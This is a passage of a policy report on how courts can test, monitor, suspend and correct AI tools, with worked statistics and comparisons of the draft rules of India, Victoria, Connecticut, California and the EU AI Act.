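6. **Notice.** The court tells all 240 people what went wrong, what it is doing about it, and whom they can call.
7. **Correction.** The court grants the legal aid. In 35 cases the hearing has already taken place without a lawyer, so a judge considers whether to hold it again.
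8. **Lesson.** The unit adds a test with incomes just above and below the limit, to run whenever the law changes. It sends the other courts a paragraph describing the fault and how to look for it.

Clerks should also report near misses, meaning errors they correct before a letter goes out.

Tracing is harder with a language model, because no formula identifies the bad outputs. In the earlier example of a summary tool that ignored tables, judges had used 410 summaries. If 150 of those cases are still open, the unit can warn the judges by email the same afternoon. For the other 260, a lawyer has to compare the summary and the judgment with the file. At half an hour each, that takes 130 hours.

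If there are too many cases to check, the unit should start with those involving custody, children or evictions, then check a random sample of the rest. It shouldn't conclude too much from a small sample, a mistake HMCTS managers made in 2024. If a random sample of 100 cases from 3,000 contains no material errors, as many as about 90 of the 3,000 could still have one.

The unit also has to check whether other documents repeat the error, because correcting a transcript doesn't help much if the judgment still quotes the old version.

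### Stopping rules

The unit should write down before release what will make it suspend a tool, for the same reason that it fixes the pass mark in advance. These rules would suit a tool with an accepted error rate of 1%:

| What happens | What the unit does |
|---|---|
| One confirmed error delays a decision on bail, custody or a protection order | Suspends the tool for such cases the same day |
| Two confirmed material errors have the same specific cause, such as an old income limit | Suspends the affected function until the supplier has repaired it |
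| A monthly audit of 100 outputs finds four or more material errors | Checks 200 more within a week, and suspends the tool if six or more are wrong |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Goes back to the old version, or suspends the tool until it has passed the tests again |
| The audit log stops recording | Suspends the tool, because nobody could trace the affected cases later |

The second check in the third rule protects against a suspension caused by chance. If the true error rate is still 1%, checking the 200 extra outputs will lead to a suspension less than 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will do so about 94% of the time.

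Before a stopped tool returns to use, it should pass its ordinary tests and a new test for the fault that stopped it, and someone other than its builders should approve the restart.

Few courts seem to plan this far ahead. The Kenyan Judiciary's AI policy comes fairly close. It requires staff to log and investigate every incident and, before release, to complete an assessment form with lines for error escalation, incident reporting and "decommissioning conditions". But the form has no suggested numbers, so a project team could write "serious malfunction" and decide later what that means.

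The manual fallback needs enough trained staff. If a program ranks 400 applications a day and a clerk needs three minutes to rank one by hand, the fallback takes 20 hours of work a day. The court therefore needs about three clerks who still know how to rank applications by hand and can drop other work at short notice. They could stay in practice by ranking the applications by hand one morning every three months while the program also runs, and the unit could compare the two rankings.

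### India's draft on incidents and remedies

The Supreme Court of India's draft has one of the fuller sets of incident rules for courts. It defines an AI incident as an event in which a tool's use, failure or wrong output harms someone, infringes a right, disrupts a court process or breaches confidentiality, or creates a substantial risk of any of these, which would probably include near misses.

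Besides starting remedial measures, the AI secretariat must record each incident's type, cause, consequences and remedy in a database. Each high court must publish a yearly report summarising its incidents. These requirements, together with the manual fallback and the duty to pass on lessons, cover much of the procedure above.

The draft's gaps are in the middle of the procedure. It sets no error threshold for stopping a tool, yet it requires any restriction on a tool to be reasonable, no broader than the problem, and supported by written reasons. Without a threshold to cite, an officer who has to argue all of this from scratch may hesitate to act. The draft also doesn't require anyone to trace the other cases that a fault affected, or to tell the people in them.

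Its special remedy is even narrower, because a party can apply to the court for an order only if a prohibited use of AI has harmed them. This would cover a defendant whose flight risk a program had scored, but not a man who lost legal aid because of an outdated income limit, since calculating eligibility is a permitted use. The draft preserves his ordinary legal remedies, but he would have to discover the error himself to use them. High courts may set up procedures for other AI grievances, and they would do well to use that power.

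The proposed rules are not in force. The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026) says each high court would bring them into force separately, and gives 15 July as the deadline for comments. The chief justice still called them a draft on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

### What parties can notice

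The man who earns €1,450 knows his income better than any auditor. Parties know when they moved out, what the doctor wrote and what they said in the witness box, and they have a strong reason to read their case carefully. Community legal organisations similarly recommended to the Victorian Law Reform Commission that members of the public be able to report inaccurate AI-generated advice. The commission agreed that courts should consider an accessible way for people to give feedback on AI systems.

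Asking people to report errors takes little staff time. Suppose a court adds a short notice and a reply form to 20,000 letters it already sends. If 300 people reply, a clerk spends ten minutes on each reply, and 60 of those people have found a real error, the court spends 50 minutes per error found. The careful review of AI drafts described earlier took about six hours per error.

People can only report an error if they know what to check. They can't check anything in a sentence such as "This court uses artificial intelligence to improve its services." A refusal letter could instead read: "A program calculated this result from a monthly income of €1,450 and a limit of €1,400. If either figure is wrong, tick the box and return this form." It should add that a person will look at the reply, and by when.

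The Victorian commission wants notices to explain how a decision was made, but accepts that complex tools can make this difficult. For finding errors, the facts behind the decision matter more than the explanation, because most people can tell when the court has their date of birth wrong but can't judge an account of how a neural network weighs words.

Like appeals, reports from parties are a biased sample, so a court can use them to find faults but not to estimate an error rate. Some people will use the form to argue their case again, which is a reason to ask them which fact is wrong.

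### Public lists, notices and labels

A court can disclose its use of AI in a public list of tools, in a notice to the parties when a tool mattered in their case, or in a statement about every use.

Connecticut's courts have had to publish a list of their AI systems every year since 2023. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the list to give each system's name, supplier and general uses, whether it made, informed or materially supported a decision, and whether it had an impact assessment before release. According to the Victorian commission, the list leaves out minimal-risk features in other products, such as autocomplete in email.

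The commission recommends a yearly list of AI tools for Victoria too, and would include even mundane tools for now because public trust is low. It cites a 2025 study in which only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems. Judges and staff would not have to disclose each use.

A list takes little work, and lawyers and journalists can use it to ask better questions, but people can't tell from it whether a tool was used in their own case. Connecticut's required fields also omit the measured error rate and known faults, which would help most in finding errors. If the list contained the entry "Legal-aid calculator: used an outdated income limit from 1 March to 26 April," a lawyer whose client was refused on 10 April would know to call the court.

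Notices in individual cases are more useful to the parties. The Victorian commission recommends notifying people when a decision that AI made or materially influenced significantly affects their rights. India's draft requires courts to tell the parties when a tool "materially assists" with work that may affect their proceedings. The word "materially" is hard to apply, because a judge who read an AI summary before the file may sincerely believe that the summary made no difference.

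Courts can decide in advance which uses require a notice, so that they don't have to ask the judge. Eligibility calculations, urgency rankings, transcripts, translations of evidence, draft decisions and any summary a judge relies on would require one, but spell-checking and keyword search would not. The case system could then use the audit log to add the notice automatically.

California's experience shows the problems with disclosing every use, even though that sounds simpler. The state first proposed that courts disclose when generative AI had produced a "substantial portion" of a work for the public. According to a report attached to the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), 12 of the 19 comments dealt with disclosure, and they disagreed. Several people wanted courts to disclose any use. One court replied that this could be an undue burden and discourage appropriate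 uses. Others asked whether "substantial" meant a percentage of the text or an important part of it.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), courts that allow generative AI need a policy that requires a label only when a work for the public consists *entirely* of AI output. The task force behind the proposal narrowed the duty because it worried that readers would take a label as a sign of unreliable work, even if the label explained that a person had checked everything. Judges who use AI to decide cases are told only that they "should consider" disclosing it.

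There are good objections to labelling everything. If every letter carried the same AI notice, people would soon stop reading it. But the narrow rule does little to expose errors. It usefully covers public chatbots, but a clerk who rewrites one sentence of an AI-written notice no longer has to label it, and the rule never covered summaries that only the judge sees. India's draft would require too much, because declaring every AI use that a court initiates would bring back paperwork that a log can replace.

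A public list that includes known faults, plus automatic notices for a fixed set of uses, seems the best compromise. Courts could record the remaining uses only in the log.

### What German payment orders show about objections

If parties are so good at spotting errors, a court might let a machine decide and examine only the cases in which somebody objects. Germany's long-established *Mahnverfahren* works roughly this way, with creditors obtaining payment orders through largely automated processing. It doesn't depend on AI, but it is a good test of relying on objections.

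When a creditor applies for an order, the court issues it without checking whether the debt exists or the amount is right, according to *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*, a guide for debtors from the welfare organisation Caritas. The debtor then has two weeks to object to all or part of the claim. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order and, for instance, seize wages. If the debtor objects in time, either party can have the claim moved to ordinary proceedings, where a court examines it, according to Gemeinde Sexau's *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*.

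Objecting is easy. The town of Gerlingen tells its residents that the order comes with a form, and that objecting is free and requires no supporting documents. People can also object in person at the court office. According to the European e-Justice Portal, a late objection still counts until the court issues the enforcement order, and after that the court treats it as a challenge to that order.

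Some people still react late. Court statistics on the Verkündungsplattform Bayern, Bavaria's official publication site, show that 27,147 of the civil cases completed in 2025 (24.3%) began as payment-order proceedings. In 6,556 of these (24.1%), the creditor already had an enforcement order before the dispute reached ordinary proceedings, which means the debtor had not stopped the automated procedure within the first two-week period. The share was almost the same in 2024. Some of these debtors may have been delaying on purpose, but others had probably been ill, confused or away.

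These percentages are not objection rates. They leave out debtors who paid, debtors who never responded, and creditors who gave up after an objection.

Even an objection rate based on complete data would reveal little about errors. Suppose courts issue 100,000 payment orders, 5,000 of them for money that nobody owes, and 10,000 people object. If 8,000 of the objectors owe the money and only want more time, then 3,000 people who owe nothing have not objected, despite a healthy-looking objection rate of 10%.

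The best evidence on debtors who don't respond is the Los Angeles audit by Worledge and colleagues, which found wrongly granted judgments even though the court briefly checks claims. Its error rates don't apply directly to Germany, but like Robodebt's unanswered letters, they show that silence is poor evidence that a claim is correct.

A court could estimate how many unopposed claims lack support by auditing a random sample. If it asked creditors for the contract and invoices in 400 randomly chosen unopposed cases and found 12 claims without support, the estimated error rate would be about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.2%. Among 90,000 unopposed orders, that would mean between about 1,400 and 4,700 unsupported claims.

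Objections are therefore a useful second check on an AI tool, but they shouldn't be the only one. They work best when, as in the German procedure, the person sees the result, knows the facts behind it, can object without cost, and gets a proper examination afterwards. A wrong refusal of legal aid can meet all these conditions if the refusal letter shows the figures and a clerk recalculates the result by hand. A summary that a party never sees doesn't meet the first condition.

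### Why appeals catch few errors

Appeals correct errors much less well in the cases where courts are most tempted to use drafting tools than in large commercial disputes with good lawyers on both sides. Defenders of light oversight often point out that a wrong decision can be appealed, and in those commercial disputes that may be enough.

Suppose a tool's errors lead to 200 wrong small-claims judgments in a year. If a quarter of the losing parties suspect a mistake, a fifth of those appeal, and 70% of the appeals succeed, seven of the judgments get corrected. These percentages are invented, but the real ones may be no higher when an appeal over €600 costs a fee and a day's wages.

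Appeal courts may also miss the error, since a transcript with a missing "not" can mislead them too. And an appeal settles only one case, as the rulings against Robodebt did. The Australian Human Rights Commission, which the Victorian commission quotes, distinguishes reviewing individual decisions from checking that the whole system works, and an appeal does only the first.

When an appeal court overturns a judgment because of an AI error, its registry could send the case number to the technical unit. This takes a minute and lets the unit look for the same fault in other cases.

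### When a court should act without an application

After a fault in its own tool, a court should correct the affected cases and tell people afterwards, provided the right answer is clear and no other party loses by it. Writing to everyone affected and waiting for applications would respect people's choices, but it would repeat the weakness of the payment orders. If 40% of the 240 people wrongly refused legal aid replied, the other 144 would go without. A clerk spending ten minutes on each case could reverse all 240 refusals in 40 hours.

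The unit should also act first when somebody is in custody or in danger, or when a child's safety is at risk. A judge should look at such a case the day the unit identifies it, before anyone drafts a letter.

Errors are hardest to correct when the winner has already relied on the judgment. Suppose a tenant lost her flat because a transcript left out a "not", and a new family has since moved in. The court should tell the former tenant about the error, but it can't simply reverse the result, because the landlord has a right to be heard and the new tenants have done nothing wrong. A judge could consider whether the error might have changed the outcome and, if so, invite both sides to a new hearing. Even if the court can't return the flat, it may be able to cancel the order for unpaid rent and costs.

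A judge who didn't decide the case should determine whether the error made a difference, since the original judge has a reason to think it didn't. The parties should pay no fee, and any time limit should run from the day they learn of the fault. If both people in a divorce settled years ago prefer to leave things alone, the court should let them.

If an error could not have changed anything, correcting the record is enough. Sending thousands of letters about misspelt street names would alarm people and make the letters that matter easier to overlook.

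Many legal systems let a court correct a clerical error on its own initiative but restrict its power to reopen the substance of a case. A court system with such a restriction should seek a rule change before it releases a high-risk tool, because changing the rules after a fault appears could easily take longer than the time allowed for an appeal.

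## Deciding which documents to keep

A court that tests its tools, keeps logs and traces its errors no longer needs every document that officials used to write. It can decide which to keep by asking who reads each document, which decision it might change, and whether a test, a log or one shared file could do the same job with less writing. If nobody can name a reader or a decision, the court can drop the document.

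From December 2027, the AI Act will require paperwork from EU courts for high-risk tools. Courts can shorten, merge or reuse these documents, but they can't drop them. They have more freedom with tools outside the high-risk class, such as hearing transcription.

### The documents in India's draft

The Supreme Court of India's draft makes a good inventory because it requires nearly all the usual documents, and its drafters can still change it.

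| Document | Likely reader | Decision it could change | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The committee that approves the tool | Whether to buy it, and for which uses | Keep two pages and attach test results |
| Technical file | Testers, and engineers after a fault | What to test, how to repair it | Leave it with the supplier, who adds a one-page summary |
| Register entry | Lawyers, journalists, other courts | Whether to question a result or reuse a tool | Keep one shared entry per tool |
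| Yearly audit report | The committee | Whether to go on using the tool | Replace with monthly results |
| Declaration for each use | Usually nobody | Hardly any | Replace with the audit log |
| Transparency report | The public and whoever funds the courts | Budgets, and which problems to investigate | Keep one, compiled from the register and the log |

**Impact assessment.** The draft requires a written assessment of every AI system but lets the committee decide whether each one is tested in a controlled environment. The assessment must cover the risk of error and hallucination, but an official could meet that requirement by writing "moderate", unless the standard format (due within six months of the rules taking effect) requires a number. A lighter regime would reverse these priorities by testing every tool and using the assessment to record the tool's purpose, whom it could hurt, its measured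 error rate and who can switch it off.

Suppliers would have to hand over a technical file that fully documents a tool's architecture and training data. A small company that rents its language model from a bigger one may not have all this information, and few people in a court could use it. Before release, testers mainly need to know which model the tool runs on, which files it can't read and how it has failed before. The supplier can keep the rest if the contract requires it to produce the file within, say, two days of a fault.

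The contract with the supplier can also serve some of the file's purposes. Bauer argues that a provider can certify working human oversight only by promising to pay when it fails, and that the promise means little unless the provider has the money and a court would enforce it. India's draft requires suppliers to indemnify courts for harm from defects. A court could add a term requiring the supplier to pay for tracing the affected cases, which would give the supplier a reason to report known weaknesses early.

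**Register entry.** The draft requires every court and tribunal in the country to keep its own register. If forty courts use the same transcription program, forty clerks will each enter the same supplier, approval date and audit results, and some will forget to update them. A single national entry listing the courts that use the tool would be less work and more reliable.

The register could also become the shared file for all other records. The draft already calls for it to contain each tool's assessment, audit and incident records. If officials wrote those records directly in the register, they wouldn't have to write them anywhere else.

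Under the draft, continued use of a tool depends on the findings in the **yearly audit report**. But the committee could make the same decision from monthly sample results, without waiting up to a year. The separate yearly cybersecurity audit should stay, because an auditor who compares summaries with case files won't discover that a stranger can log in and read the files.

The log replaces the declaration that a court would make for each of its own uses of AI, but it does not replace every signature. Under the draft, an officer must certify that an AI transcript is accurate. The certificate is worthless if she signs it without listening to the recording, but if it lists the passages she compared with the recording, a party can check her work.

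The draft also requires parties to declare their own AI use. Resistance to such duties can endanger the whole set of rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving an American effort to write AI rules for the courts, partly because of worries about burdening litigators.

**Transparency report.** India would have three kinds of yearly report on much the same subject. Each of the 25 high courts would publish a transparency report, each of the 26 AI committees would report to its chief justice on AI adoption, and the apex body would publish a national governance report. That makes 52 reports a year, not counting those from tribunals and commissions. The same incident could appear in the incident database, the register, the transparency report and a collection of best practices. One public page with figures drawn from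 the register would give readers as much information and let them compare courts without opening 25 files.

### The case for paper

Requiring a written explanation before a court buys an AI tool can prevent mistakes that would be harder to fix later. Suppose an official has to explain how a tenant could challenge an AI-drafted eviction order. She finds that the notice goes out only by email and that a fifth of tenants have never given the court an email address. Fixing this before the contract is signed takes an afternoon. Testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the drafts themselves were fine.

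A written assessment works only if its writer thinks while writing it. When the template is long, it is easiest to copy last year's assessment and change the name of the tool. A few questions that can't be answered by copying, such as "Which ten people outside the project did you talk to, and what did they object to?", would probably do more good than forty boxes to fill in.

Outsiders also need documents, because they can't run tests on confidential files. For example, the briefing that HMCTS managers received in March 2024 recorded that the team had examined 109 of 609 cases, which is how outsiders can tell that the search ended too early. If the managers had settled the matter by phone, outsiders would have to rely on their account.

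The AI Act now relies on this kind of access. As amended, Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents created under the Act. An equality body that suspects a court tool of treating foreign names differently can request the assessment and the test results, but only if those documents exist.

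The unit will also need a record of its own decisions. Otherwise, if a statistician sets a pass mark of two errors in 300 and then leaves, her successor may raise it to six because a supplier complains, without knowing why it was two.

These are strong reasons to keep documents that record why a court bought a tool, who accepted which risk, and why somebody ended an investigation. They hardly apply to 20,000 declarations that a judge used the approved summary tool. A court should be more reluctant to drop records of choices than records of routine events, even if few people read either.

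### What the documents cost

The best-known estimates come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to ease the AI Act. They concern companies, so they are only a rough guide for courts.

Registering an exempt system in the EU database takes about two and a half hours, or €100 at €40 an hour. Documenting a high-risk system and supplying information about it cost about €8,000. At the same hourly rate, that would pay for 200 hours of an auditor's time, enough to read 400 case files at half an hour each. A court system that builds its own tools has to decide whether the documentation or the audit would protect people better.

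The Commission estimated that its AI proposals would save a total of €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of this came from removing companies' duty to ensure AI literacy, which it assumed costs each company €1,000. Most of the rest came from postponing the high-risk rules until standards were ready. Lawmakers relaxed the literacy duty but kept it, so companies may never see much of that saving. The Commission had no reliable evidence for calculating the cost of its other measures.

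The surveys in the same document suggest that uncertainty about the rules is a more common complaint than paperwork. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized businesses about their difficulties with the Act, 30% mentioned uncertainty about its scope and rules, 18% mentioned access to standards and guidance, and only 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures. A central technical unit might therefore save courts more time by publishing one good completed assessment than by cutting the template from twelve pages to eight.

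### The dispute over easing the AI Act

The European Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider digital package. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it promised that the whole package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 while upholding fundamental rights. Start-ups had asked for something similar a month earlier. Their association, the European AI Forum, complained in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) that overlapping laws made small companies document and assess the same things twice, which raised costs and slowed innovation.

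That complaint is fair, since describing the same risks twice protects nobody. The final law lets courts reuse their data protection assessments. It also gives small and medium-sized suppliers, and slightly larger ones, a simplified form for the technical file.

Many campaigners opposed any change. *The EU must uphold hard won protections for digital human rights* (2025), a joint letter published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged the Commission to stop reopening the Act and enforce existing protections instead.

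The Commission wanted to abolish the EU database entry for tools that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk class, arguing that such tools pose no significant risk. EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection board and supervisor, supported simplification in general but opposed this change. They warned that it would encourage providers to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to, since nobody outside the provider would see the claim.

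EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes a letter making a similar case, signed by 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals. According to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*, the signatories argued that saving €100 per company didn't justify the loss of accountability. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) added that the Commission had counted the savings but not the costs, such as the extra work for authorities that would have to find exempt tools without a register.

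The critics were right about this form. The Commission estimated that abolishing it would have saved at most €148,500 a year across the EU. In the same document, it estimated the cost of a full-time official at about €60,000 a year, so the saving would have paid for about two and a half officials. Searching for unregistered tools in 27 countries could easily cost an authority that much.

Lawmakers kept the registration duty but removed two fields from the entry, including the summary of why the provider considers the tool exempt. Authorities can still request the provider's written reasons, but the public can see only that the provider claims an exemption for a court tool, not why. This is a pity, because a bar association would be well placed to notice a bad argument.

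People disagreed about the final deal as much as they had about the proposal. In its statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the EU presents the deal as making compliance easier while keeping the main provisions intact. In *EU*, Amnesty International and other groups jointly called on lawmakers to reject the text because it weakened the Act. The delay probably matters more to courts than any change to the forms, since it gives them another sixteen months to use high-risk tools without the Act's high-risk duties.

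Nobody in the dispute seems to have estimated how many harmful errors the documents prevent. Without that estimate, supporters of cutting the documents could show only that they cost money, and critics could show only that they make scrutiny possible.

### Three regimes for one court system

An invented example can at least show what the choice of documents depends on. A court system makes 20,000 decisions a year with the help of five AI tools. An update introduces a fault that leaves errors in 2% of the decisions even after judges review them. That is 400 faulty decisions a year, or about 33 a month.

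The documentary regime has separate papers for each tool, a declaration for each use, and one audit of 300 files a year. The layered regime has one shared file per tool, an automatic log, a monthly sample of 100 files, and tests with planted errors, so that one check can catch what another misses. The minimal regime has only a short register entry. All three also let parties report errors on a reply form.

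The comparison assumes that the fault starts the day after a check, that auditors recognise it in any affected file they read, and that staff then stop the tool at once.

| | Documentary | Layered | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a year on documents and reports | 400 | 100 | 10 |
| Hours on declarations, at three minutes each | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hours on reading audit files, at 30 minutes each | 150 | 600 | 0 |
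| Hours on planted-error tests and log searches | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Hours on replies from parties | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total hours** | **1,600** | **900** | **60** |
| Spoiled decisions before discovery, if parties can't see the fault | 400 | 38 | No limit |
| Spoiled decisions before discovery, if parties can see it | 150 | Fewer than 38 | 150 |

The 400 hours for documents include 60 hours per tool, which is roughly equivalent to the Commission's €8,000 figure spread over three years. The other hours are guesses, and the totals exclude the cost of the logging software.

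A monthly sample of 100 files has an 87% chance of including at least one affected file, so auditors need 1.15 samples on average to find the fault. About 33 spoiled decisions pass each month, which gives the figure of 38. If the fault started at a random time instead of just after a check, the average number of spoiled decisions would fall to about 200 for the yearly audit and 22 for the monthly one.

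The last row assumes that one affected person in fifty reports the error and that the unit sees a pattern after three reports. Under those assumptions, the documentary regime finds the fault no sooner than the minimal one, although it takes 1,540 more hours. But the minimal regime has almost no chance of catching errors such as a letter missing from a summary that the parties never see.

A court that wants to keep its document-based oversight can improve it without any extra reading. If the auditors read 25 files a month instead of 300 once a year, about 84 faulty decisions would get through instead of 400.

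### When the layered regime loses its advantage

The assumption that auditors recognise every affected file is generous. This table shows how many spoiled decisions pass on average if they recognise only some:

| Share of affected files that auditors recognise | Monthly sample of 100 | Yearly audit of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 400 |
| 50% | 53 | 420 |
| 20% | 101 | 570 |
| 5% | 350 | 1,540 |

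If the auditors are equally good, a monthly sample lets fewer affected files pass than a yearly audit. The two perform equally, each letting about 400 pass, if monthly auditors are so rushed that they recognise only about 4% of affected files while a careful yearly audit recognises them all. This is an extreme case, but it could happen if the monthly auditors read the AI summary first and never open the file.

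The rule for acting on errors also affects how many decisions pass. If the unit waits for a second error with the same cause before suspending the tool, about 50 decisions pass instead of 38. If it only counts errors and investigates when a month's sample contains four or more, about 94 pass, assuming 1% of decisions already had unrelated errors. Auditors should therefore record the cause of each error as well as the total number of errors.

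The layered regime can lose its whole benefit if managers are slow to stop a faulty tool. Each month between finding the fault and stopping the tool adds 33 spoiled decisions, so after about eleven months the regime has done as badly as a yearly audit followed by immediate action. Officials ignored the warnings about Robodebt for far longer.

The staff hours also depend on the declarations. If the documentary regime replaced them with a log, it would need only 600 hours a year, 300 fewer than the layered regime. In a year with a new fault of this kind, the layered regime's extra 300 hours would spare about 360 people a spoiled decision, at 50 minutes each, which is a very good use of staff time. If such a fault appeared only once in ten years, preventing each spoiled decision would take more than eight hours. That may still be worthwhile in custody cases, but perhaps not for parking fines.

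Finally, the comparison doesn't count the faults that the documents prevent, although preventing faults is their main purpose. If the extra documents stopped nine out of ten such faults before release, the documentary regime would let through an average of 40 spoiled decisions for each fault that would otherwise have occurred, about the same as the layered regime's 38. No evidence suggests that assessments prevent anything like that share, and people writing an assessment before the purchase can't foresee what a supplier's update will break two years later. A court system could find out more by checking whether the assessment had mentioned each of its last twenty faults, and whether anybody had acted on it.
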